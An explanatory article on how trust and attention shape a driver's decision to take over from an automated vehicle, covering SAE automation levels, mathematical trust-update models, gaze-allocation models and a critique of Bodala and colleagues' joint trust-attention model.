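# How trust and attention shape a person's decision to intervene when supervising an automated vehicle

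## What does supervising an automated vehicle ask of a person?

An automated vehicle is a car or truck that does some or all of the driving itself for long stretches at a time. Most automated cars on the road still need a supervisor, usually the driver, who watches the vehicle and the traffic and takes control when the vehicle is about to make a mistake. Research on supervision draws on psychology, robotics and traffic safety. Much of it examines how the supervisor's trust in the vehicle and attention to it affect the decision to take control.

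Suppose a driver is travelling through a suburb at 50 km/h. For twenty minutes her car has steered, kept its distance and stopped at lights without a mistake. Her phone buzzes and she starts to read a message. A cyclist begins to cross the road sixty metres ahead.

She now has to intervene, which means taking over without the vehicle asking her to. She has to look up from the phone, notice the cyclist among the parked cars and signs, and understand that the cyclist is crossing rather than waiting at the kerb. She then has to judge that the car will fail to brake, decide to take over, and press the pedal hard enough. A lapse at any step can make the intervention fail. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) similarly distinguishes between having eyes on the road, grasping the scene, intending to step in and being able to control the car, which develop at different rates. A foot on the brake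 is therefore weak evidence that the driver understands the situation.

A person driving by hand brakes on seeing the cyclist, but a supervisor must also predict what the car will do, and that takes time. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second. If it were going to slow comfortably for the cyclist (at 3 metres per second squared), it would start braking about 2 seconds after the cyclist moved off. Hard braking on a dry road (at 7 metres per second squared) would have to start by about 3.3 seconds. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car slows down therefore has roughly 1.3 seconds to conclude that it will not, decide, and act. If she spends the first two seconds finishing the message, she has the same 1.3 seconds for all six steps, and after twenty minutes without a fault she has good reason to expect the car to brake.

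### Who watches, and who is the fallback

The type of automation determines how much of this sequence the driver is responsible for. The usual classification comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation under all conditions in which a person could drive). The original table (SAE International, 2014) lists who monitors the road and who serves as the fallback at each level. The fallback is whoever resumes driving, or brings the vehicle to a safe stop, when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was built for.

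At Level 2, the vehicle controls steering and speed together, while the person watches the road and is the fallback. At Level 3, the vehicle does all of the driving and watches the road itself under defined conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but the person is still the fallback. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) summarizes Level 2 as requiring "continual driver supervision" and Level 3 as requiring human driving after an alert or an evident malfunction. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, whether or not the person performs it. According to the 2021 edition, a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver.

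Strictly, only drivers at Levels 1 and 2 supervise, which is how SAE International defines the word in its 2018 edition. SAE requires less of the person in a Level 3 car, who must be receptive, meaning able to turn their attention reliably to a signal when it comes. SAE gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can become aware of without having monitored it.

In a Level 3 car, the equivalent of the alarm is the takeover request, a signal for the person to take control. (SAE calls it a "request to intervene", but here an intervention means a takeover that nobody requested.) After giving the signal, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds. The person doesn't have to work out that something is wrong or when to look up, but still has to make sense of the scene and drive. The driver with the phone gets no such help, because her car has not detected its own mistake.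 A Level 3 user should also react without a request to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken tie rod that drags the car to one side, but is not expected to catch the automation's errors of judgement.

The distinction matters for reading the research because the cars people supervise are often of a different kind from the cars experimenters simulate. Level 2 is common. In China its penetration rate in passenger vehicles has reached 70.5 percent, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, while the first permits for Level 3 cars, in December 2025, covered only two models on designated roads. Elsewhere Level 3 has been shrinking. Germany allows Level 3 drivers to watch a film or read a book in slow traffic, but heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that only three models offered the option,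 from BMW and Mercedes, and that both makers have backed away from it. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). Mercedes has also suspended its system in the United States, which Dnistran describes in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* as the only one of its type in private cars there.

BMW is focusing for now on what the industry markets as "Level 2+". The chair of the SAE committee rejected that label in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying there are no in-between levels. The driver of a "2+" system has all the duties of a Level 2 supervisor, however capable the system is.

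Many experiments nevertheless put people in simulated Level 3 cars. In one, *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 participants went through phases of automation, handover, manual driving and takeover while researchers tracked their gaze. The design of a Level 3 car allows participants in such a study to look at a tablet, but a Level 2 driver who did so would be neglecting the job. Timing people's responses to a takeover request can also show how quickly they return to driving, but not whether they would have noticed the problem unprompted.

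*Modeling the Interplay of Trust and Attention in HRI* (Bodala, Kok and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment closer to the suburban drive. Participants rode in a simulated vehicle while doing arithmetic on a second screen, and later in the session they could override the vehicle whenever they saw fit. The paper describes no takeover requests. A cyclist crossing the road was one of the four critical events, which are situations that a vehicle may fail to handle safely. Unlike the driver with the phone, participants did not choose their distraction, because the experimenters assigned it and awarded points for it.

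### Trust, attention and their neighbours

Everyday speech doesn't distinguish between several of the relevant ideas. When we say a driver "relies on" her car, we may mean that she trusts it, ignores it, or just leaves it switched on.

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the vehicle's actions, shaped by past experience with the vehicle. Definitions vary. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) combine two popular ones in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, the willingness to be vulnerable and the attitude that the vehicle will help a person reach their goals. Both definitions require something to be at stake. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that when there is no risk or uncertainty, a person has certainty and control instead of trust.

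Attention is how much of a person's perception and thought goes to the vehicle and road. Trust alone doesn't determine it. A driver who thinks her car is unreliable may still look at her phone because the message is from her child's school, and another who trusts the car completely may still watch the road out of habit.

Reliance is the observable behaviour of leaving the vehicle in control. A person can rely on a car without trusting it much. For example, a commuter with a sore wrist may leave the automation on and worry all the way home. Another driver may trust the system but switch it off because she enjoys driving. Feng distinguishes readiness from trust and reliance, since a person may willingly hand over the driving but be unable to resume it, or distrust the automation but be able to step in.

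Workload is the mental demand that a person's tasks place on them at a given time. A high workload can accompany either low or high attention to the road. A demanding secondary task (anything the person does besides supervising or driving) tends to pull attention off the road. But when the demand comes from the road itself, as at a crowded junction in heavy rain, a supervisor may have a high workload and give the traffic her full attention. On an empty motorway her workload is low, but her attention may still wander.

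Situation awareness is the understanding a person builds from what they attend to. Petersen and colleagues follow the standard account, in which it means perceiving the relevant things, comprehending them, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor who is watching a cyclist but does not realize that the cyclist is about to swerve around a parked van has attention without full situation awareness. Situation awareness can also briefly outlast attention, as when a driver who glanced down half a second ago still knows roughly where everyone is.

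### Four possible outcomes

Whether the driver in the suburb should take over depends on what her car would do if she left it alone. She may or may not take over, and the situation may or may not require it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person intervenes** | Correct intervention. The person prevents harm, at the price of effort and an interrupted task. | Unneeded intervention. The person loses the benefit of the automation, and abrupt braking or steering may create a new hazard. |
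| **Person does not intervene** | Missed intervention. The result may be a near miss, a crash, an injury or a death. | Correct reliance. The vehicle copes and the person loses nothing. |

Missing a necessary intervention is much more serious than making an unneeded one, which is usually just a nuisance, although a driver who brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A missed intervention can kill, and the US road safety regulator collects reports of serious crashes that happened with Level 2 systems engaged. According to Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively when necessary is the key to the safety of the whole arrangement.

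Trust is one factor that makes people more prone to one error or the other. Calibrated trust matches what the vehicle can do in the current situation. Overtrust exceeds that level and makes missed interventions more likely, while undertrust falls below it and makes unneeded interventions more likely. A driver whose trust is well calibrated on the motorway can therefore be overtrusting if they keep the same level of trust on a street full of cyclists.

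A simulator cannot put participants in physical danger, so experimenters have to penalize errors in some other way. Petersen and colleagues used points that counted towards cash bonuses. Their simulated car held its lane and speed at 70 miles per hour but could not steer around stopped vehicles. Participants earned one point for each target they found in a visual search task. They lost 15 points if they came within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle (about two and a half seconds of travel) before changing lanes, and 25 if they hit it or set off the automatic brakes. Acting late therefore wiped out the points from 15 completed searches, while participants who took over too early missed only the points from the searches they gave up. As on a real road, missed interventions were penalized more than unneeded ones, but the difference was far smaller, and participants may have taken more risks with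 the car than they would with their own lives at stake.

On a real road, it is also hard to tell which column of the table a drive belongs in. Once the driver has braked for the cyclist, no one can be sure whether the car would have braked on its own. This is easier to determine in a simulator, because the experimenter controls what the vehicle does. In the first part of Bodala and colleagues' session, participants reported the critical events they noticed but could not affect the outcome, partly so that they would see what the vehicle did when nobody stepped in.

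### Inferring what nobody can observe

Researchers cannot measure trust and attention directly, as they can speed, so they have to infer them from data they can observe. Statisticians call such quantities in a model latent variables.

A probabilistic model describes how likely some things are, given others. If we know how often attentive and inattentive supervisors look at the road, we can use a supervisor's glances to estimate how likely she is to be attentive. For example, an attentive supervisor might have her eyes on the road 90 percent of the time and an inattentive one 30 percent, and we might consider the two states equally likely before observing her. If we then see her eyes on the road, the probability that she is attentive rises from 50 to 75 percent, because attentive supervisors look at the road three times as often. A second, independent observation of the same kind raises it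 to 90 percent.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the assumptions. If inattentive people look at the road in 60 moments out of 100, perhaps because they stare ahead while daydreaming, the first glance raises the probability that the person is attentive to only 60 percent. Calling a variable "trust" or "attention" also doesn't guarantee that it matches what psychologists mean by the word.

The two usual sources of data are trust ratings and eye tracking, and Bodala and colleagues used both. After each critical event, participants rated their trust in the vehicle on a continuous scale from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). A headset recorded their eye movements, and software labelled whether they were looking at the screen that showed the drive.

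Trust ratings are direct and easy to collect, but they have well-known weaknesses. Kohn and colleagues object that a single number hides how trust depends on context and changes over time, and that occasional questionnaires are poorly suited to tracking those changes. They also criticise the habit of writing new questions for each study without first checking what the questions measure. Eye tracking provides a nearly continuous record, but only of where the eyes point. The 2020 experiment labelled gaze only by screen, so it counted a participant gazing at the simulated sky the same as one watching the cyclist. The reason for a glance also affects what it shows. In Feng's example, a driver looks at roadworks because the vehicle told her to. Her gaze falls on the same spot as it would if she had looked spontaneously, but it is weaker evidence that she understands the scene. Some researchers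 also use gaze to measure trust, which assumes a particular relationship between the two.

Gaze data and trust ratings also differ in timing. Gaze data cover the seconds before a driver takes over or fails to. A trust rating given after a critical event already reflects how the event turned out, so researchers have to estimate the driver's trust at the moment the cyclist moved off from earlier ratings and an account of how trust changes between ratings.

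## How do trust and attention change over time?

A driver's trust changes mainly when something happens, such as the car braking for a cyclist or failing to, while her attention can shift several times within ten seconds. Most models therefore describe either how trust changes after each event or what a person looks at and when, but not both. It helps to understand each process separately before combining them, as Bodala and colleagues did.

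### Updating trust from the latest event

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an early experiment that tracked trust from trial to trial. Participants ran a simulated orange juice plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

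Lee and Moray described these ratings with a linear equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give in this form (slightly rearranged here):

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t. P(t) is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F(t) records whether a fault occurred. φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and A₂ is negative if faults lower trust. φ₂ and φ₃ allow for delayed effects from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise.

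Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of trust carries over from each trial to the next, a fault lowers trust by 2 points, and there are no delayed effects. Trust is then 2 points lower on the trial with the fault than it would have been without it, 1.6 points lower on the next trial, and about 1.3 points lower on the one after that. The loss halves roughly every three trials. It is equally large and fades equally fast whether the fault is the first the person has experienced or comes after years of use.

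Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why these influences should simply add up, and that it needs measures of performance and faults, which are specific to the experiment. A juice plant's performance can be measured as its output divided by its input, but it is less obvious how to score a car that stops safely for a cyclist a little later than the driver would have liked.

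Researchers still use linear updates for driving. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted the equation T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c separately to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. T is trust, each step k lasts one second, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The automation never failed, so b captures how a difficult road alone changes trust. The value of a determines how quickly trust changes. If a were 0.98, for example, half of the eventual effect of entering a long construction zone would appear within about 34 seconds. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted and tested the equation on the same drive for each person, so they showed that it can describe a drive but not that it can predict the next one.

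### Inferring trust from what a person does

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) assigns a probability to each possible level of trust between 0 and 1, whereas a linear update gives a single estimate. It revises those probabilities as the person acts. OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model in which a hidden variable, here trust, changes from one time step to the next and affects what researchers can observe at each step.

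OPTIMo divides an interaction into short windows, and each window involves two calculations. The first uses the robot's performance, p, to predict where trust has moved:

expected trust(k) = trust(k−1) + ω₁ + ω₂p(k) + ω₃[p(k) − p(k−1)]

The three ω values represent a constant drift, the effect of current performance, and the effect of a change in performance, and they differ from person to person. The model spreads some probability around the expected value because people don't all react the same way every time.

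The second calculation uses the person's behaviour to update the probability of each possible level of trust. If she takes control for no outside reason, the low levels become more probable because she is more likely to do this when her trust is low. OPTIMo uses trust ratings in the same way when they are available, along with button presses she makes to report that her trust has increased, decreased or stayed the same.

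In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) tested the model on 21 robotics researchers. They supervised a simulated drone that followed roads, forest paths and coastlines, and could steer it themselves when it strayed. Xu fitted a separate model to each person's first five one-minute sessions and tested it on the other five. In one participant's model, each three-second window of good performance raised trust by 0.0064. The first window of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further window lowered it by 0.0089. This person therefore needed about six seconds of good flying to make up for the first three seconds of a failure.

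For the same participant, the model predicts a very abrupt decision to intervene. With no outside reason to take over, it gives a 99.6 percent chance of intervention when trust is steady at 0.8, but a chance below 0.01 percent when trust is steady at 0.9. Five minutes of one person's behaviour is little evidence for such a sharp threshold. In 72 percent of windows in the test sessions, the model was right about whether the participant was intervening.

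OPTIMo has no variable for attention. If the drone drifts off course while a participant is looking elsewhere, he won't intervene, and the model will count his inaction as a sign of trust. Xu describes a similar problem, in which an inattentive person keeps reporting that his trust has gone up even though the robot keeps failing. The model may then give high probability to two quite different levels of trust.

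### Counting good and bad experiences

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, start from the observation that trust tends to settle down as a person gains experience with the same machine. Their model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Expected trust is

trust = α / (α + β)

One model describes a person's trust with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and narrows as its two parameters, α and β, grow. Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person thought of the machine before using it. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) favours this approach over dynamic Bayesian networks because the beta model includes a mathematical account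 of how trust stabilizes. *TIP* (2023) extends the method to teams, where a person also learns from a colleague's reported trust in a robot the person hasn't used.

Suppose the driver in the suburb starts with a good total of 9 and a bad total of 1, so her trust is 9/10, or 0.9. Each success adds 1 to the good total, and each failure adds 3 to the bad total. The car then fails to brake for a cyclist, so her bad total rises to 4 and her trust falls to 9/13, or about 0.69. To get back to 0.9, she needs a good total of 36, nine times the bad total, so the car has to succeed 27 more times.

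A driver with ten times as much experience reacts differently:

| Experience before the failure | Trust before | After one failure | After 27 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Both drivers need 27 successes to recover their trust fully, but the experienced driver loses much less of it. A new owner who sees a failure in the first week may therefore stop using a system that a more experienced owner would keep using after the same failure.

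The weights also affect where trust ends up. If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, Guo and Yang show that trust approaches

rwₛ / [rwₛ + (1 − r)w_f]

With the weights above and a car that succeeds 90 percent of the time, trust settles at 0.75. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, this driver will undertrust the car however long she uses it. With equal weights, her trust would settle at 0.9.

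Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. Participants steered the drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, helped by an imperfect automatic detector. They rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers combined the other 38 people's data with that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

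That comparison puts OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang altered the rival models so that all three used only the drones' performance, which removed the interventions OPTIMo is designed to learn from. The beta model also didn't fit everyone. Some participants' trust kept rising and falling instead of settling, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

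The model is also hard to apply to a car because Guo and Yang assume that every task ends in a clear success or failure and that the person learns the result at once. Driving isn't divided into such tasks. If every quiet minute counts as a success, the driver's trust recovers from the failure with the cyclist in 27 minutes, but if only encounters with cyclists crossing in front of her count, it may take months.

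### Do failures weigh more than successes?

Many researchers believe people lose trust faster than they gain it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 people who tried to recognize pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

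Correct recommendations from the aid raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. In the fairest comparisons, where participants' own answers were the same and only the aid's advice differed, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a correct one raised it.

This doesn't mean that a failure has three times the weight of a success in a person's mind, because someone who trusts a machine a lot has more room to lose trust than to gain it. Suppose a person weighs successes and failures equally, so that her trust is the share of her experiences that were good. After 7 good experiences and 3 bad ones, her trust is 0.70. Another success would raise it to 0.73 and a failure would lower it to 0.64, so the failure has more than twice the effect. At a trust level of 0.9, a failure would have nine times the effect of a success.

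People's final level of trust gives a better idea of the weights. After 40 trials, average trust in Yang and colleagues' experiment was about 57 with the 70 percent aid, 74 with the 80 percent aid and 82 with the 90 percent aid. If trust settles at these levels in the beta model, a failure would have between 1.4 and 2 times the weight of a success. This estimate is rough because trust may not have settled by then, but Guo and Yang, who estimated the weights directly, also found that failures weighed more for most people. The weight of 3 in the driver's example is probably high.

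How much a failure lowers trust also depends on the outcome. When Yang and colleagues' participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 if they ignored the advice and were right. Correct advice raised trust more among people who had first chosen wrongly. If the same holds in a car, a driver who brakes in time for the cyclist will lose less trust in the car than one who hits him, although the car made the same mistake in both cases.

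Trust losses can be much larger when people have little experience. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked through two tasks with a robot that first succeeded and then failed in each. Trust fell by about 20 points out of 100 after each failure. The beta model predicts large early drops, but these tasks differed so much from picture recognition that other explanations are possible. After the first failure, the robot apologized with a sad face, and people regained 44 percent of the trust they had lost. The beta model cannot account for this recovery because the robot had not yet succeeded again.

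There is less evidence from driving, and some of it fits poorly with the idea that people keep a lifetime count of successes and failures. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people videos of an automated car dealing with hazards such as a broken-down truck. One group first watched ten successes and the other ten failures. Both groups then watched 20 videos in which the car was right 95, 80 or 70 percent of the time, and their trust ratings quickly adjusted to its accuracy.

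A person who kept a running total would adjust more slowly. Suppose both groups began with one good and one bad experience and gave failures a weight of 3. After 20 videos at 95 percent accuracy, trust would be 0.88 in the group that started with successes and 0.37 in the group that started with failures. People may therefore give recent events extra weight, as they do in Lee and Moray's equation. The questions may also have contributed to this result because they were about trust in the situation just shown. Participants also sat safely in front of a screen, and each video paused for nine seconds while they decided whether they would take over.

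### How often should a supervisor look?

In the 1960s John Senders studied how often a person has to look at each of several dials to keep track of them all. According to the sampling theorem from engineering, reconstructing a signal requires measuring it at least twice during each cycle of its fastest component. A person therefore has to look twice as often at a dial that moves twice as fast. Similarly, if a car drifts from side to side in its lane once every four seconds, its driver should look at least every two seconds.

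This rule depends only on how fast things change, not on how much each change matters or how much effort looking takes. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan weighed the benefit of each new look against the time and effort it takes away from something else. What a person learned from the last look becomes less useful as time passes, so the supervisor should look again when the expected benefit of fresh information outweighs that time and effort.

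Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to describe where people actually look. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In a common form of the model, the attention that an area attracts is

s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

where s, ef, ex and v are weights. Salience is how strongly something stands out, and effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new there, and value is how much that information matters.

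The driver's phone is salient when it buzzes, and she expects to find a new message on it. Once she is reading, it takes effort to look back up. After the car has driven for twenty minutes without a mistake, she expects to see little new on the road. Only the road's value still gives her a strong reason to watch it, because missing a cyclist matters far more than missing a message.

Expectancy and value are enough to work out whether a glance is worthwhile. Suppose that a glance at the road carries a penalty of 1 unit, in time and interruption, and that missing a failure carries a penalty of 200. If a glance always lets the driver catch a failure, its expected benefit is 200 times the chance that there is one. Looking is therefore worthwhile only when she believes that chance is greater than 1/200, or 0.005. If a glance lets her catch only half of all failures, the threshold doubles to 0.01.

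If trust is the driver's believed chance that the car will not fail, looking is worthwhile until trust rises above 0.995. In the beta model, a driver with 1 bad experience needs 199 good ones to reach that level. One more failure, with a weight of 3, raises that number to 796. So one failure can keep a driver watching long after her trust has returned to 0.9.

This reading of trust is a simplification. A person who rates her trust at 90 out of 100 doesn't usually mean that she expects the car to fail one time in ten. Trust, defined as willingness to be vulnerable, also depends on the stakes, which belong under value. With a child in the back seat, the same driver might consider a missed failure 400 times as bad as the effort of looking, and so look whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.0025, even if she thinks the car is as reliable as before.

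She also thinks a failure is more likely to have begun the longer she looks away. Suppose she thinks a failure has a 0.001 chance of beginning in any given second. After five seconds, the chance that one has begun is about 0.005, so she should look up. If she halves her estimate of the per-second chance after the car drives faultlessly for a while, she can wait ten seconds, in which the car covers about 140 metres at 50 km/h. Experiments are needed to determine whether drivers who look less are making a reasonable calculation of this kind or have become complacent.

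The calculation also assumes that the driver can still respond to a failure at her next glance. In the cyclist case, the driver had only about 1.3 seconds to act. Someone who looks up every five or ten seconds would miss most failures of that kind, even if she had weighed the trade-off well.

### Attention as a trade-off between two tasks

Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, turned this trade-off into a simulation that runs in steps of a tenth of a second. A simulated driver divides her gaze between the road and a search task on the car's display. Each movement of the eyes between the two takes 0.2 seconds. While she looks at the display she has to estimate the car's position from memory, and her uncertainty about it grows:

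new uncertainty = √(old uncertainty² + position noise² + timing noise²)

If the noise stays the same and she starts out almost certain, looking away for four times as long doubles her uncertainty. As her uncertainty grows, the expected value of the driving task falls, because the car is more likely to leave the lane. She looks up when continuing the search is no longer worth the risk. Jokinen and colleagues found this policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program received penalties for leaving the road or driving at the wrong speed and rewards for finishing searches.

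Jokinen and colleagues represent trust in automation as a learned tolerance for uncertainty. When lane-centering assistance is on, their simulated driver tolerates more uncertainty, and the expected value of driving falls more slowly while she looks away. She takes longer glances at the display and finishes the search sooner.

The researchers adjusted the model's noise levels to match a simulator study in which people drove at 60 or 120 km/h while searching displays of six or nine items. The model accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average glance length across the eight conditions, but only 53 percent of the variation in how far the car strayed sideways. Without adjusting the model further, they compared its predictions with a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, and report that it captured how drivers' glances changed with lane assistance at different speeds.

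The simulated driver watches the road only to stay in her lane at a suitable speed. The model includes no hazards, so it cannot predict whether she would notice a cyclist. Her trust also stays fixed once training ends, so a bad experience with the assistance would not make her look up sooner the next day. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that other recent work on simulated drivers also draws on theories of attention, but they do not cover models of control passing between a vehicle and its driver.

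The trust models have the opposite gap, because they assume the person notices how each event turns out. A driver reading a message when her car brakes dangerously late for a cyclist may not notice, and then her trust will be just as high at the next crossing.

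## How does one model join trust, attention and intervention?

Bodala and colleagues modeled a supervisor's trust and attention together. In their model, a person who trusts the vehicle more watches it less, and both trust and attention influence whether the person intervenes.

Their paper is a three-page late-breaking report, a format conferences use for early results. It shows the model's structure in a diagram but gives only one equation, for attention.

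### The variables and the links between them

The model moves forward one critical event at a time and uses nine variables.

| Symbol | Variable | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| T | Trust | Latent, so the model infers it |
| A | Attention | Latent, so the model infers it |
| S | Trust rating | The participant's answer after the event |
| E | Eye tracking | Whether the participant looks at the screen showing the drive |
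| W | Workload condition | The experimenters' choice of secondary task |
| C | Type of critical event | The experimenters' choice of scenario |
| B | Perceived event | The participant's report of having noticed the event |
| O | Takeover | The participant's decision to override the vehicle |
| Y | Outcome | How the event ended |

Bodala and colleagues divide a person's experience with the vehicle into two phases. In the learning phase, she only watches, as she might during a demonstration. In the interaction phase, she can override the vehicle and may keep revising her trust in it. Perceived events (B) belong to the learning phase, and takeovers (O), all of which are interventions, belong to the interaction phase.

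A person's trust and attention each carry over from one event to the next. Her trust after one event and her workload also affect her attention at the next. Her decision to intervene then depends on her trust, her attention and the type of event.

High trust can lead to a missed intervention in two ways. A trusting driver may miss a cyclist because she is reading her phone, or she may see him but expect the car to brake. A chime that makes her look up could help if she is reading, but not if she is already watching him.

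Including attention also changes what researchers can learn when a person does nothing. OPTIMo, which has no variable for attention, treats inaction as a sign of trust. Suppose that an attentive driver leaves the car in control 60 percent of the time when her trust is high and 20 percent of the time when it is low. An inattentive driver does so 90 percent of the time, whatever her trust. If high and low trust are equally likely to begin with, inaction by a driver who was watching raises the probability of high trust to 75 percent. Inaction by a driver who was looking at her phone leaves it at 50 percent, because she would probably have done nothing anyway. (This leaves out the link from trust to attention, which would make looking at the phone itself a sign of trust.)

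### The attention equation

For one participant, and with slightly simpler symbols than in the paper, the equation is

A(t) = A(t−1) + β_T × T(t−1) − β_W × [W(t) − W(t−1)]

A(t) is attention at event t, and T(t−1) is trust after the event before it. W(t) is 1 if the participant has a high workload at event t and 0 if she has no secondary task. The two β values are coefficients that the researchers estimate from the data. They also estimate a coefficient for medium workload, although the printed equation includes only the high-workload term.

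Bodala and colleagues describe both coefficients as negative and conclude that higher trust and higher workload each lower attention. This is right for trust, but the equation has a minus sign in front of β_W, so a negative β_W means that higher workload raises attention. The minus sign may be a misprint, or the coefficient in the results may have the opposite sign from the one in the equation. The intended direction is clear because Bodala and colleagues also report in their laboratory's online summary that higher workload lowered attention.

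An example with invented numbers shows how the equation behaves. Suppose a driver's attention starts at 1.00 and her trust can range from 0 to 1. β_T is −0.1, and high workload lowers attention by 0.30. She starts a demanding secondary task just before event 2 and finishes it just before event 5. The car handles every event except event 3.

| Event | Trust beforehand | Change due to trust | Change due to workload | Attention |
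|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0.73 |

The equation uses the change in workload, so a secondary task shifts attention once when it starts and back again when it ends, however long the task lasts. Trust lowers attention at every event, and by event 5 these small effects add up to 0.27, almost as much as the effect of the secondary task.

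At event 4, the driver's attention keeps falling, only a little more slowly than before, even though the car has just failed and her trust has dropped from 0.70 to 0.40. This is odd, because we would expect her to watch the road more closely after a failure. As long as trust cannot go below zero, no failure can increase her attention. If her trust stayed at 0.50 and her workload didn't change, her attention would reach zero after 20 events and then become negative.

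This happens because the equation has no term that brings attention back to a normal level. The exact behaviour depends on the scale of latent trust, which Bodala and colleagues do not state. If zero stands for average trust, a distrustful person has a negative value, and her attention keeps rising for as long as her trust stays below average. Attention keeps falling in someone whose trust stays above average. This may matter little over a short simulator session, but over a year of commuting the predicted attention would make no sense.

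Jeevanandam and Jain avoid the problem because their trust equation carries over only part of the previous value, so trust settles when conditions stay the same. An attention equation of that kind might be

A(t) = 0.8 × A(t−1) − 0.1 × T(t−1) + 0.2

With trust steady at 0.9, attention now settles at 0.55. If a failure then cuts trust to 0.4, attention rises to 0.60 at the next event and continues towards 0.80. In this version, trust sets the level at which attention settles, whereas in the printed equation it sets how fast attention declines. For a driver who has trusted her car for months, the printed equation predicts that she will watch less every week, while the revised one predicts that she will watch a small but steady amount.

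The equation makes two further simplifications that matter for supervision. It has no random term, so it cannot account for lapses unrelated to trust or the secondary task, such as daydreaming. It also gives attention a single value for each event, although timely intervention may depend on where the driver is looking during a particular second or two.

### The experiment

Bodala and colleagues tested three hypotheses: that the model would be consistent with the data, that workload would affect attention, and that trust would affect attention.

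Forty-eight people with driving licences took part. Their average age was about 24, and 17 were women. The drives took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one town map for each phase. Besides the crossing cyclist, participants encountered a vehicle at a T-junction, a car in front that stopped suddenly and an oncoming vehicle that swerved.

In the learning phase, the researchers randomly assigned participants to do no secondary task, arithmetic at a medium pace, or arithmetic at a fast pace. In the interaction phase, everyone did arithmetic at the medium pace. Participants earned points for each problem they solved and lost points for crashes and for critical events they missed.

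These points gave participants a reason to look away, and that reason grew stronger with their trust, as in the trade-off Sheridan described. The group without arithmetic had no such reward, so trust may have affected their gaze less. The equation doesn't account for this possible difference, because it uses the same trust coefficient with and without a secondary task.

The researchers excluded three participants because their behavioural data were incomplete and nine because the eye tracker had technical problems. That left 36 people, or about 12 in each group if the exclusions were spread evenly.

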